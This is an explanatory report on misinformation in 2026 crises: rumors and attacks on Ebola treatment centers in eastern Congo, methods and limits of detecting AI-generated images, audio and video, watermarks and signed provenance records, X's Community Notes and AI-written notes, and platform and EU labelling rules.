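The commenters and the radio listeners may be different people. That week 885 of the 1,547 posts came from Kinshasa, more than 1,700 kilometers from the center of the outbreak, and many commenters probably live there too. Listeners in the east had to decide whether to open a coffin and whether to send a sick child to a treatment center. In one segment, Radio Moto answered questions about why families shouldn't open coffins. It would help if stations explained the money too, without cutting back on that kind of advice. The clips record only what stations broadcast, and nobody knows how many listeners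 believed it.

### Attacks on treatment centers and health workers

The first arson attack followed a dispute on May 21, when staff at a hospital in Rwampara, near Bunia, refused to release the body of a local footballer because of the risk of infection. His parents insisted that he had died of typhoid. Protesters then threw objects at the hospital and set fire to isolation tents. Six patients fled, but responders later found them all. Two nights later, unidentified attackers burned tents in Mongbwalu, and at least 13 of the 28 patients with suspected Ebola there went missing. Insecurity Insight's *There is no Ebola in the Congo* (2026) describes both attacks and notes that the organization recorded 49 arson attacks on Ebola facilities during the 2018–2020 outbreak.

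After the Rwampara attack, Muyaya posted that no patient had fled, then corrected himself, so an official source briefly spread a false report about whether infectious patients had escaped. The monitoring picked up nothing published by ALIMA, the aid organization that ran the tents, although journalists quoted its condemnation of the attack.

Insecurity Insight recorded six more incidents between June 15 and 20. Residents of Bunia destroyed a treatment center. In Butembo, armed men took a woman and her six-year-old daughter, who had tested positive, from a hospital. The two later turned up at a treatment center about 18 kilometers away. In Beni, residents beat two health workers who had come to disinfect a dead person's home, and reportedly accused them of inventing the disease for profit.

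*As mentiras que alimentam ataques contra profissionais de saúde*, a BBC Verify investigation by Silva and Mwai (2026), links false claims to attacks on centers, assaults on health workers and disrupted burials. The Beni case supports this link most directly. In Rwampara a rumor may have made the crowd angrier, but the family's immediate complaint was that the hospital wouldn't give back their son. Some accusations combined a rumor with this kind of complaint. Many families suspected that health workers kept bodies in order to sell organs, and in late May relatives of a patient in Bunia nearly beat a burial team to death, The Standard reported.

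Social media gave little warning of this violence. Few commenters mentioned burials, which seem to have provoked the first attacks. Aid workers heard growing threats to burn health centers in Butembo, but the analysts found none in public posts. Insecurity Insight thinks the threats may have been spreading in closed groups. Anyone responsible for a clinic's safety would have learned more from staff who talked to people in town than from thousands of public comments.

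The attacks continued through the summer. In August, a day after people attacked another ambulance, WHO's incident manager in Congo, Thierno Baldé, said his teams faced some kind of reaction from communities almost every day, according to allAfrica's *Motorbike Riders Carrying the Sick May Hold Key to Response Boost* (2026).

### Looking for synthetic media

A fake TikTok video from Uganda appeared to show Jane Ruth Aceng, as health minister, closing all schools because of Ebola. JamiiCheck, a Tanzanian fact-checking service, ran it through a detection tool and concluded that AI had generated the speech. JamiiCheck's *FALSE Dr. Ruth Aceng announces school lockdown* (2026) also reports that Aceng had left office in May and that a senior health official had said schools in border districts would stay open, which was enough to reject the claim without the tool.

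AI also played some part in material aimed at Americans. On May 17, according to Nehring and Sittig, "AI-powered conspiracy channels" were posting about Ebola alongside anti-vaccine activists and supplement sellers, but few people saw the posts. Gounder, in *The Ebola Disinformation Playbook Activated in Under 12 Hours*, found a larger audience for such claims. Within two days of the first confirmed reports, a search for phrases such as "ebola bioweapon" returned 50 videos with 2.6 million views. A broader search for Ebola videos returned 640 with 68 million views. Both searches selected videos by subject, so the counts don't show how many used AI.

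People in the region had already used AI in health rumors. Early in 2026, Africa Check (2026) examined false videos about an outbreak in Uganda of Nipah, another deadly virus, and found AI-edited clips mixed with old Ebola footage. Pačes and Liegertová write that people who call the real Ebola outbreak in Congo staged typically use old or misleadingly captioned photographs of health workers in protective suits.

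Synthetic media may have been more common than these few cases suggest. Insecurity Insight was looking for harmful narratives, not checking whether a person or a program had made each item. A comment written by a chatbot would look like any other. The analysts used nothing from closed groups, although they note that footage of alleged attacks commonly circulates on WhatsApp before it reaches X. A cloned voice giving false advice in Swahili could have reached thousands of people in Butembo without appearing in this data.

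The evidence shows that the main rumors could spread without AI. The "Ebola business" rumor circulated in short comments about unpaid nurses and missing money, and the ghost coffin rumor spread by word of mouth. This fits the argument that demand limits false content more than production does. Insecurity Insight describes one Congolese account that constantly posted that Ebola was a Western bioweapon, reusing old stories about COVID-19 and laboratories in Ukraine, but had about 100 followers and almost no reach. A fake message from a doctor people already trust is more worrying because it could spread through their family groups.

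### What responders did

Responders relied heavily on local people, as the Red Cross had in the outbreak of 2018 to 2020. In June a Bunia radio station was broadcasting a program to counter misinformation, as ABC News' *As Ebola spreads in Congo* (2026) describes, and the authorities launched an online campaign against mistrust. The UN peacekeeping mission trained about 60 community leaders in Mambasa, according to Radio Okapi's *À Mambasa, les leaders d’opinion s’unissent contre la désinformation* (2026). In August the International Rescue Committee (2026) was training leaders and volunteers across Ituri to correct rumors, report possible cases and collect people's concerns. WHO worked with motorbike riders because they often carried sick people and could help trace infections.

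In July, John Kabarole Tibasima III, chief of Bahema-Boga in Ituri, threatened to take people to court for spreading false information about Ebola, according to allAfrica's *Le chef de Bahema-Boga part en guerre contre la désinformation sur Ebola* (2026). The threat may quiet some people, but it could make them afraid to tell a volunteer what they have heard. A court would also have trouble deciding what to do with someone who repeats that response money has gone missing.

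Other efforts came late. In November, six months into the outbreak, Save the Children trained 25 journalists to check information at a two-day workshop in Bunia, according to allAfrica's *25 journalistes formés à Bunia pour lutter contre les rumeurs sur Ebola* (2026). The radio clips from June suggest that broadcasters were already good at correcting myths. They might have gained more from help with explaining how patients recover and how responders spend the money.

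Some signs suggest that acceptance of the response improved. Radio news in June described people in Mongbwalu and Mambasa who had resisted the response for weeks and were now seeking care voluntarily. After two health workers in Bunia reportedly died of Ebola, most commenters expressed sympathy instead of denial. Responders also reached more of the people who had been in contact with patients. They traced only 62% of known contacts in June, according to DevelopmentAid's *The second epidemic* (2026), but followed up 79% to 84% in the eight weeks before December 2.

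The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, and better transport or security could have raised the rate without any change in trust. The rate was still below WHO's 95% target, and was lowest in North Kivu. WHO still lists community fear among the obstacles, along with insecurity, poor phone coverage and a lack of resources.

Where patients die is a more direct sign of whether they get care. Of the 40 deaths Congo reported on December 1, 25 occurred outside treatment centers (Herriman, 2026, *Ebola outbreak update as of December 1*). Some of those people may have stayed home because they feared the centers, while others may have lived behind a front line or found no free bed. In September, all 29 beds at one center in Butembo were full (Polity, 2026, *Moving target*), so the lack of a bed mattered more than any rumor for some families there.

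## How synthetic images, audio and video are told from real ones

A fake video showed Uganda's health minister closing the schools. Checking whether she was still in office exposed it, and would also have exposed a human impersonator. Fact-checkers have three main ways to examine a suspicious image, recording or video. They can compare it with other evidence about the event, run it through software that estimates whether it is synthetic, or look for provenance data that a camera or an AI tool left in the file.

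### Comparing a clip with other evidence

Journalists call the first approach open-source verification because it relies on maps, satellite images, weather records and other material that anyone can consult. Fact-checkers used it heavily after a glacier collapsed on the border between Nepal and Tibet on August 26, 2026. The resulting flood killed more than 1,380 people in Nepal and left over 5,100 missing, according to *Reality Check* by WITNESS, an organization that helps people document human rights abuses on video. The debris reached the valley floor at about 8:30 a.m., and the first falsely labeled video was online by lunchtime. Climate Fact Checks' *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* reports that most of the fakes were not made with AI.

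The quickest check is to look for older copies. A fact-checker takes still frames from the video and runs each through a reverse image search, which finds matching pictures online. The Quint's *AI-Generated Visuals Falsely Shared as Real Videos of Nepal Floods* reports that such a search found one "Nepal flood" clip in a post from March 21, five months before the flood. The earlier date disproves the caption whether or not the clip is synthetic. Finding no match proves little, because a new clip has no older copies and search engines can't search private WhatsApp groups.

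The next step is geolocation, which means finding where the camera stood. The fact-checker matches the skyline, slopes, road layout and buildings with maps, satellite images and other photographs of the place.

Investigators can then use shadows to check the claimed time. On flat ground, an object's height divided by the length of its shadow equals the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. If a 3-meter pole casts a 3-meter shadow, the sun is at 45 degrees. If the sun was at only 30 degrees at the time and place in the caption, the shadow should have been about 5.2 meters long, so the caption is wrong. Weather records and changes to buildings can also rule out a date. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, which WITNESS staff wrote, includes an edited picture of an intact shopping center in Kut, Iraq, with a timestamp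 from October 2025, although the building had burned in July.

Satellites and scientific instruments can show whether an event happened. When people online called the Nepal flood a hoax, Full Fact's *No, the Nepal flash flood was not a hoax* cited satellite images, seismic records, reporters at the scene and verified footage. This is strong evidence that the flood happened, but it doesn't show that any particular video of it is real.

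If possible, the fact-checker also contacts the person who filmed the footage. That person may have other shots from the same spot and the original file, which often records the date and device. Someone who was there can also answer questions about what was behind the camera. In a war, a blackout may make contact impossible, or a call may be too dangerous for the person who receives it.

Even a precise location doesn't prove that a video is genuine. On June 15, 2025, Iranian state media circulated a video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. Some investigators declared it authentic after matching it to the buildings and to other footage, and one worked out the exact coordinates of two strikes. Forensic experts who ran it through AI detection tools found blurring around parts of the frame and an explosion that affected motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally. Nobody disputes that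 the strikes happened, but the experts never settled whether someone had altered the video. Matching the location can't show whether the Russian flag videos from Ukraine are genuine either, since the streets are real and only the soldier may be fake.

Open-source verification still works fairly well on reposted clips. Compression blurs fine detail but usually leaves landmarks such as a hill or a minaret recognizable. Cropping does more damage because it can remove those landmarks, and reposting hides who filmed the clip. Audio, such as a leaked phone call, gives investigators much less to check because it has no visible landmarks.

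### How detectors work and what compression does to them

A detector is a program trained on many examples of real and synthetic media. It scores each new file, and the user or developer chooses a threshold above which a file counts as synthetic. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real files.

Many detectors depend on faint traces that people can't see, such as unusual patterns in the fine texture of an image. Social networks compress files by discarding fine detail, which often removes these traces. The compression differs between networks. *TrueFake* (2025), for which researchers shared 60,000 images on each of three networks, reports that X left pictures of up to 768 by 768 pixels unchanged, while Facebook varied the compression from picture to picture. A detector could therefore work on a picture from X but fail on the same picture from Facebook.

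Forwarding adds further losses. To imitate it, *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) sent each of 20,000 real and synthetic images through WhatsApp, Telegram and other services two to six times. It also photographed images on screens, because copies often reach fact-checkers that way.

Finding a small edit in a real photograph is especially difficult. *SDiFL* (2025) tested programs that mark the altered part of a picture, and all of them did worse after social networks compressed the images. The results also varied widely. On a scale where 1 means the marked area matches the altered area exactly, one program scored 0.89 on one set of WhatsApp images and 0.02 on another.

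### Accuracy outside the laboratory

Developers of detectors often report high accuracy, but the figures may come from old or easy tests. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025) points out that the fakes in most test collections still come mainly from an older kind of generator. Some collections also contain accidental clues. If all the real videos have one frame rate and all the fakes another, a detector can score well by learning the frame rate.

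The most relevant recent test for crises is *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), which ran seven detectors on fakes from nine sources. Its main measure, AUC, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real video. A perfect detector gets 100%, and random guessing gets 50%. The average for the seven detectors was between 51% and 57% on fakes from open-source generators and between 44% and 54% on fakes from closed ones. In 26 of the 63 detector-source pairings, the AUC was below 50%, meaning the detector tended to rate real videos as more suspicious than fakes.

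The researchers also set the thresholds so that only 5% of real videos caused a false alarm. The detectors then caught an average of 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator, compared with the 5% that flagging one video in 20 at random would have caught.

A second test, *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), put 10,000 videos through simulated rounds of reposting. Some of the real videos had optical flaws from the camera that a detector might mistake for signs of AI. Most of the detectors built on vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, tended to label videos as real and missed most of the fakes.

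These results are much worse than the estimate from Sam Gregory, who was WITNESS's executive director when the IFRC launched its *World Disasters Report* in March 2026. He said detectors are about 85% to 90% accurate in the best circumstances, with high-quality files, little compression and a major language such as English or Spanish. Fact-checkers also use commercial services, which may do better than the seven detectors in the August test. But OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) summarizes a study of at least 40 viral AI-generated items in Brazil, in which detection tools also frequently failed.

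War footage is harder still to check because many detectors look mainly for flaws in faces. Tech Policy Press' *AI Detection Was Built for Faces* reports that several forensic teams ran into this limit with the video of the strike on Evin prison, which showed an explosion. Cheap phones and slow connections also make detection harder by producing small, heavily compressed files. Experts who examined a video of a former president of Ghana warned that compression combined with darker skin could mislead the detectors.

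Audio detectors are also weaker in languages missing from their training data. Experts cited in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) mention this problem with recordings in Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic. Newer detectors are supposed to work in any language, but a person who doesn't speak the language still can't tell when the software has made a mistake. Detectors also failed on a suspected walkie-talkie conversation from the war in Sudan, because radio alters the frequencies in a voice and the detectors had been trained on other kinds of recording.

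Detectors also flag real footage as fake. In Georgia, one flagged a video that was evidence in a legal case against protesters. The video had blurred areas and a red circle around an important detail, and human experts explained that these were ordinary edits. Footage in which an aid worker has blurred patients' faces to protect them could be wrongly flagged in the same way.

### Why most flags can be wrong

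If a detector is right 90% of the time on both real and synthetic clips, the top of Gregory's range, the share of the clips it flags that are actually synthetic still depends on how common synthetic clips are among those it checks.

A detector that flags 90% of synthetic clips and 10% of real ones is right less often when few clips are synthetic. If 50 of 1,000 clips are synthetic, it flags 45 of them along with 95 real clips, so only about a third of its 140 flags are correct. If 500 are synthetic, it flags 450 of them and 50 real clips, so nine out of ten flags are correct.

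| Synthetic clips in 1,000 | Fakes flagged | Real clips flagged | Flags that are correct | Unflagged clips that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 10% |

The last column shows that clips that pass are less likely to be real as fakes become more common. When fakes are rare, a clip that passes is almost certainly real, though it was very probably real before the test too. When fakes are common, one in ten clips that pass is synthetic. Even the figures in the first row would be too optimistic for a detector as weak as those in the August test. If it caught 6% of the fakes and flagged 5% of the real clips, it would flag 3 of the 50 fakes and about 48 real clips.

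Nobody knows the starting share for a particular war. Gregory thought AI content might make up a majority of what fact-checkers were seeing from the Middle East, but in EDMO's totals for March it accounted for no more than about half of European fact-checks on the Iran war, and probably less. Fact-checkers pick suspicious items, so the share among all the clips on someone's phone is presumably lower. The first row of the table would apply to an agency that ran every incoming photograph through a detector, while the second would be closer for one that tested only clips with other signs of fakery.

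Using several detectors helps more when they are independent. In the first example, flags from two independent detectors would raise the probability that a clip is synthetic to 81%. The second flag adds very little if both detectors were trained on similar data and make errors on the same kind of compression. For VERA Files' *Fact check*, an Indian team ran one supposed Nepal flood video through five detectors, and all five flagged it as synthetic. The detectors may share weaknesses, so the team sensibly examined the video by eye as well.

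A detector's score can mislead because of the same arithmetic. The Quint's detector gave one flood video a score of 95.9%, but that score does not account for how common fakes are among the clips people send in. The reporters already had other reasons to suspect the video, since its scenes looked inconsistent and no credible source had published them.

### WITNESS's rapid response and its standard for detectors

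Most local journalists lack access to the best detectors or to people who can interpret the results. In March 2023 WITNESS set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious files from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers to media forensics specialists. In September 2026 it launched its first regional version, in Brazil, with local fact-checkers.

WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* reports on the cases from the first two years. About 30% came from Africa, 28% each from Asia and Europe, and 14% from Latin America. Audio made up 64%, video 31% and images 5%. In 36% of cases, some of the most advanced detection tools gave no reliable result. In a third of cases, the experts also used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracing related accounts.

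The 36% figure is based on a small number of cases. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports over 40, or about two a month. People probably send the force files they couldn't assess themselves, so the failure rate on everyday material may be lower. The figures also end in April 2025, before the video generators of late 2025 made realistic scenes with sound much easier to produce.

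WITNESS calls the analysis timely, but its overview gives no turnaround time. People planning to rely on the service in an emergency need to know it, because an answer that takes two days may be fast enough for a newspaper or a court but is too slow for a town where a cloned voice has just announced an evacuation.

About a third of the cases involve authentic media that someone has called AI-generated, according to WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026). These cases are harder because one clear flaw can show that a file is fake, but finding no flaws doesn't prove it is real, since compression may have hidden them. When a candidate in Ghana dismissed a real video of his own speech as a deepfake, the experts confirmed that it was real but struggled to produce evidence that would convince the public.

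Comparing voices can help show whether a recording is real. One team made its own AI imitation of a Bolivian businessman and compared it with a leaked recording. In another case, a native Spanish-speaking linguist helped confirm that a recording of Evo Morales, Bolivia's former president, was authentic. Both methods need genuine samples of the speaker's voice. There are plenty for a former president, but there may be none for a nurse in Butembo whose voice appears in a family group chat.

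WITNESS used these cases to write a standard for judging detectors, called TRIED. According to anlen and Wojciak, in *TRIED*, a good detector should meet six requirements:

- work on the noisy, compressed files people really share
- explain its results and its limits in plain terms
- be affordable and usable for the people who need it
- perform equally well across languages and groups of people
- get regular updates and retests
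- fit into a wider process of verification

In 2025 WITNESS proposed the TRIED standard to NIST, the US agency that develops technical standards. TRIED is a checklist and doesn't rank products, so a buyer still has to test a detector on local material. An agency in eastern Congo could do this cheaply by collecting 100 genuine voice messages in Swahili from its own staff, forwarding them through WhatsApp and counting how many the detector flags as synthetic.

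### Signed records and watermarks

Provenance data records a file's origin when it is made, so people don't have to guess the origin from traces. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its signed records content credentials. A camera or program writes a record of how it made the file, computes a short digital fingerprint of the contents, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches, but an editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry to the record.

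A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the caption is true. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene, or of a screen playing a synthetic video.

The record is also easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploading, resizing, converting or taking a screenshot of a file can remove it. A photograph forwarded through WhatsApp may therefore arrive without its record.

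Watermarks are more durable than signed records, and more likely to survive a screenshot, because they are part of the image or sound itself. However, they carry much less information. Google's SynthID makes slight changes that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. OpenAI began adding SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and it offers a public page where anyone can check a file for OpenAI's marks. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the watermarks survive being sent through WhatsApp.

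Watermarks helped expose fakes after the Nepal flood. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, used OpenAI's page to show that supposed before-and-after photographs of a town, posted on Facebook, were fake. Full Fact's *Fake footage of Nepal-Tibet flood circulates online* reports that a SynthID mark showed that a video shared thousands of times came from Google's AI. Detectors seldom give such quick and nearly conclusive results.

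A missing watermark doesn't prove that a file is real. Someone may have removed the watermark, or the generator may never have added one. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* notes that many developers have little reason to adopt such measures. Gregory said that SynthID would identify much of the AI content about the Iran conflict, while the IFRC warns that watermarks are easy to bypass or remove. They can both be right, because people chasing views tend to use whatever tool is handy, while a military unit planning a deception can choose a generator that doesn't add watermarks.

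Finding a watermark can also mislead. OpenAI's page detects signs that its tools processed a file, but those tools can edit a real photograph as well as invent a scene. If a relative uses AI to sharpen a blurry photograph of a missing child, the result may have a watermark even though the child and the place are real.

### Danger to witnesses and doubt about unsigned footage

A record that helps prove a video is genuine can also help an armed group find the person who filmed it. Even without a name, a time, a location and a device model may be enough to identify someone in a small town. In the IFRC's report, Jacobo Castellanos of WITNESS lists surveillance, exposure of sensitive information and greater dependence on large technology companies among the risks of provenance systems. In November 2026 WITNESS called for stronger privacy protections in US rules on provenance.

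A witness can reduce the danger by leaving the location out of the record. The witness can also give the signed original to a trusted organization and publish a copy without the record. Viewers then have to trust the organization instead of checking the signature themselves, and the organization has to keep the original safe from hackers and the police.

Castellanos also warns of a trust gap between footage that people can verify this way and footage they can't. This problem could grow as camera signatures become more common. Suppose again that 950 of 1,000 clips are real, and that none of the 50 fakes has a valid signature. If only 5% of the real clips are signed, about 5% of unsigned clips are fake, almost the same share as among all 1,000. If 90% of the real clips are signed, the unsigned clips consist of 95 real ones and the 50 fakes, so about a third are fake.

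Viewers would then have some reason to suspect unsigned footage in general. But many of the people who sent those 95 real clips would have old phones, many would have only WhatsApp to reach the outside world, and some would have removed the record so that nobody could trace them. A missing signature should therefore be treated as almost no evidence that footage from a war zone is fake, and an agency that wants the original should first ask whether the person can send it safely.

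## What platforms do: labels, payment rules and user-written notes

A watermark or signed record helps most people only if the app they are using reads it and shows them the result, because few will download a video from their feed and upload it to a verification page. Unlike fact-checkers, social media companies also control who sees a post and who earns money from it.

A platform can delete a post or rank it lower so that fewer people see it. It can also attach a label or a note, which leaves the post visible but may make people believe it less or decide not to share it. Messaging apps can limit how many chats a person can forward something to at once. A platform that shares advertising revenue with its users can stop paying the person who posted it, which doesn't affect the current post but makes the next one less profitable.

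### How user-written notes work

X relies heavily on Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes, usually with a link to a source, about posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. If a simple majority decided, a large group with one political view could publish notes against its opponents.

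To apply this rule, software uses past ratings to estimate where each rater stands on a scale of opinion. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the formula it uses to predict a rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings and iᵤ is how generous this rater usually is. The rater's position on the scale is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and the formula predicts a good rating. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for generosity and shared opinions. X publishes a note if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and some other conditions are met. If only one side likes a note, shared opinion accounts for most of its good ratings in the formula, so iₙ stays low.

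The formula also holds notes back until enough people have rated them. If k people have rated a note and their ratings exceed what the other terms predict by an average of r, then iₙ is roughly r × k / (k + 9). If r is 0.6, a note scores 0.21 after five ratings and needs 18 to reach 0.40. This stops a few friends from getting a bad note published, but it also delays good notes.

Research that Laprevotte cites found that X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Some good notes never get enough ratings. Among older notes that Laprevotte found would have passed with more ratings of the same quality, 44% got no further ratings from eligible raters after the first day. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger than those behind several notes X has already published. In a test on past data, this rule published almost 36,000 additional notes, but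 the notes that X had also published appeared a median of only 0.9 hours earlier.

### Delay and the Burj Khalifa video

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurements of the effects of notes in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They tracked 40,078 posts on X from March to June 2023, and 6,757 of them received a published note. They compared each noted post with a weighted mix of posts that had spread in the same way until the note was published but never got a published note themselves.

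After a note appeared, a post got 46% fewer reposts than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only 12%, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

| Time from post to note | Fewer reposts after the note | Fewer reposts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

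In the group where notes took longest to appear, posts gained views faster after the note than the comparison posts did, so a late note may draw attention to a post people had stopped looking at.

Other results are mixed. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one study in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61%, and a later one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement. Delay could explain some of the difference, if notes work once they appear but usually appear too late to change total engagement much.

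A fake video from the 2026 Iran war appeared to show the Burj Khalifa in Dubai collapsing. It had more than 12 million views before a crowd-sourced checking system debunked it, according to Arab News' *War images and video footage created by AI erode trust* (2026).

Earlier studies found that roughly 80% of engagement had occurred before a note appeared. If those 12 million views were also 80% of the video's eventual total, about 3 million would remain. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced later views by 13.5%, so a note at that point would prevent about 400,000 views, less than 3% of the total. A note that appeared after the first million views would prevent about 1.9 million. More importantly, nearly everyone who still watched the video would see the correction next to it, whereas at least 12 million views actually came without one.

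### Notes written by AI

Platforms can get notes sooner by having software write them. X has allowed this since September 2025, but only people rate the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this arrangement. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run Community Notes, built a program called the Community Writer. Their paper, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), reports that this one program wrote 52% of the notes X published in June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

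AI note writers can't start on a post immediately, because X sends it to them only after users have asked for a note or otherwise questioned the post. In the largest stream available to them, half the posts were already more than three hours old. The note then has to wait for human ratings, so faster writing removes only part of the delay.

In the most independent test, Li and Bakker (2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*) ran their own AI note writer on X for three months from November 2025. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts. Raters near the political center scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher, but the difference was smaller among raters further from the center, especially on the right. X still published a smaller share of the AI notes (13%, against 18% of the human ones), probably because they arrived later and collected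 fewer ratings.

The AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. It had no reverse image search and couldn't read Google's watermarks. This weakness matters because Slaughter and colleagues found some of the largest effects for notes that warned of altered media. Raters also said more often that the AI notes weren't needed (37%, against 26%), often because the AI writer had taken a joke literally.

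A high rating also doesn't prove that a note is accurate. The Community Writer uses versions of Grok, the chatbot that misidentified footage of the bombed school in Minab. The program is supposed to reject any note that calls a video old unless the linked source shows the same video, a safeguard that should help with recycled war footage.

### Notes in divided countries

User-written notes did badly in at least one fast-moving crisis, the UK riots of 2024. The British research group Demos found that the notes were largely invisible to users and failed to curb the false information behind the riots, according to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*.

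Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, replaced professional fact-checking with user-written notes in the United States in 2025. It then asked its Oversight Board, a body that reviews its moderation decisions, where else it should introduce the notes. The Board warned in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, that notes could contribute to real harm in repressive states and ongoing conflicts. It advised Meta to withhold them from countries with conflict and high polarization, Engadget reported. According to Laprevotte, Meta has since concluded that its system, which publishes only 6% of proposed notes, is too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend the pilot to more countries.

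Manipulation is a serious risk because blocking a note takes fewer people than publishing one. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress targeted helpful notes. An army or a militia could organize that many raters in a small country. Even honest raters may fail to agree during a war. If supporters of one side reject every report that their own forces hit a hospital, a true note about the attack may never appear.

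### Current rules on AI war footage

On March 3, 2026, a few days after the bombing of Iran began, X changed its payment rules. A user who posts an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing it loses their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, and permanently after another violation. The user can still post such videos, as 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* points out. X finds violations through Community Notes or through data that AI tools leave in a file, according to The Free Press Journal's *Crackdown On Fake War Footage?*

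A late note is still useful for this purpose, because the suspension applies to future income. But the rule doesn't cover old footage presented as new, which is more common than AI footage, and a government spreading propaganda doesn't need the money. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in November X was also testing automatic labels that explain why its software flagged a post, so that creators can dispute the decision.

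Meta previously required users to label realistic AI video and audio, but not images. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content* that on December 2, 2026, Meta extended the requirement to images and announced that it would limit the reach of unlabeled content it detects. Meta will also stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule. Creators can make a post eligible for recommendation again by adding the label, or ask for a review if they think Meta made a mistake, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*.

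YouTube and TikTok also ask creators to label AI content, as Addicting Info's *How to label AI-generated content* notes. TikTok's guidelines have prohibited realistic AI depictions of crisis events that never happened.

All of these rules have the same weakness. People who want to deceive won't label their fakes, so a platform has to find the fakes itself.

### The fake video from Haifa

The Oversight Board examined how well Meta did this in a case from the June 2025 war. On June 15, someone in the Philippines posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings on a Facebook page that posed as a news outlet and had 161,000 followers. The caption presented the video as live footage from the Israeli city of Haifa, and it got more than 700,000 views.

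Six users reported the video a total of nine times, but Meta's software never passed the reports to a human reviewer. The software sent the video to outside fact-checkers the same day, but they had too many items to review and didn't get to it. Meta had activated its crisis protocol for the war, but its automated moderation worked as before.

Meta could automatically detect and label AI images, but not video or audio. For those, it relied on users to disclose AI use or on a stronger "High Risk AI" label that only its policy staff could apply. When the Oversight Board took up a case about one AI video, Meta's staff decided it was too late for a label to matter. The Board's March 2026 decision, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, overruled Meta and held that the video should have had the High Risk AI label.

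The Board also asked who ran the page. Meta then investigated and disabled three accounts for violations such as misrepresenting their identity and artificially inflating engagement, which removed the page and the video. The page had been eligible to earn money on Facebook. Investigating the accounts behind a viral "live" video might have stopped the page much earlier than judging the video itself.

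One case can't show how often this happens, but the Board found several copies of the video on Meta's platforms weeks later, none of them labeled. It also cites a study in which only some of the images and videos from Meta's own AI tools carried provenance data and received proper labels. Even less public evidence exists about enforcement in languages other than English. Meta had fact-checkers in Israel and the Philippines but none in Iran. The Board asked Meta to publish detection figures by language and country, but Meta is free to reject the Board's policy recommendations, as WITNESS explains.

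### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make AI generators to mark the output so that software can recognize it. Since August 2, 2026, those who use AI tools professionally have had to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. They must also disclose when AI wrote a text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

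The 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems but kept the August date for disclosure. It gave companies whose generators were already on the market more time to add the marks, apparently until December 2, 2026, so the marking duty should now apply to older tools too.

Someone who posts a fake in a purely personal capacity doesn't have to disclose it, and the Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. In a war, the marking duty could therefore matter more than the disclosure duty, because a commercial generator adds the mark whoever is using it. The mark will help only if platforms read it and people haven't removed it.

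### Free expression and evidence of war crimes

The Oversight Board holds that a restriction on speech must do more than prevent people from being misled. It must protect something more specific, such as people's safety, and be the mildest measure that would work. The Board didn't think the Haifa video was likely to cause imminent violence, so it wanted a label, which leaves the video available. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, by contrast, the Board ordered Meta to remove a deepfake because it contained hate speech against refugees.

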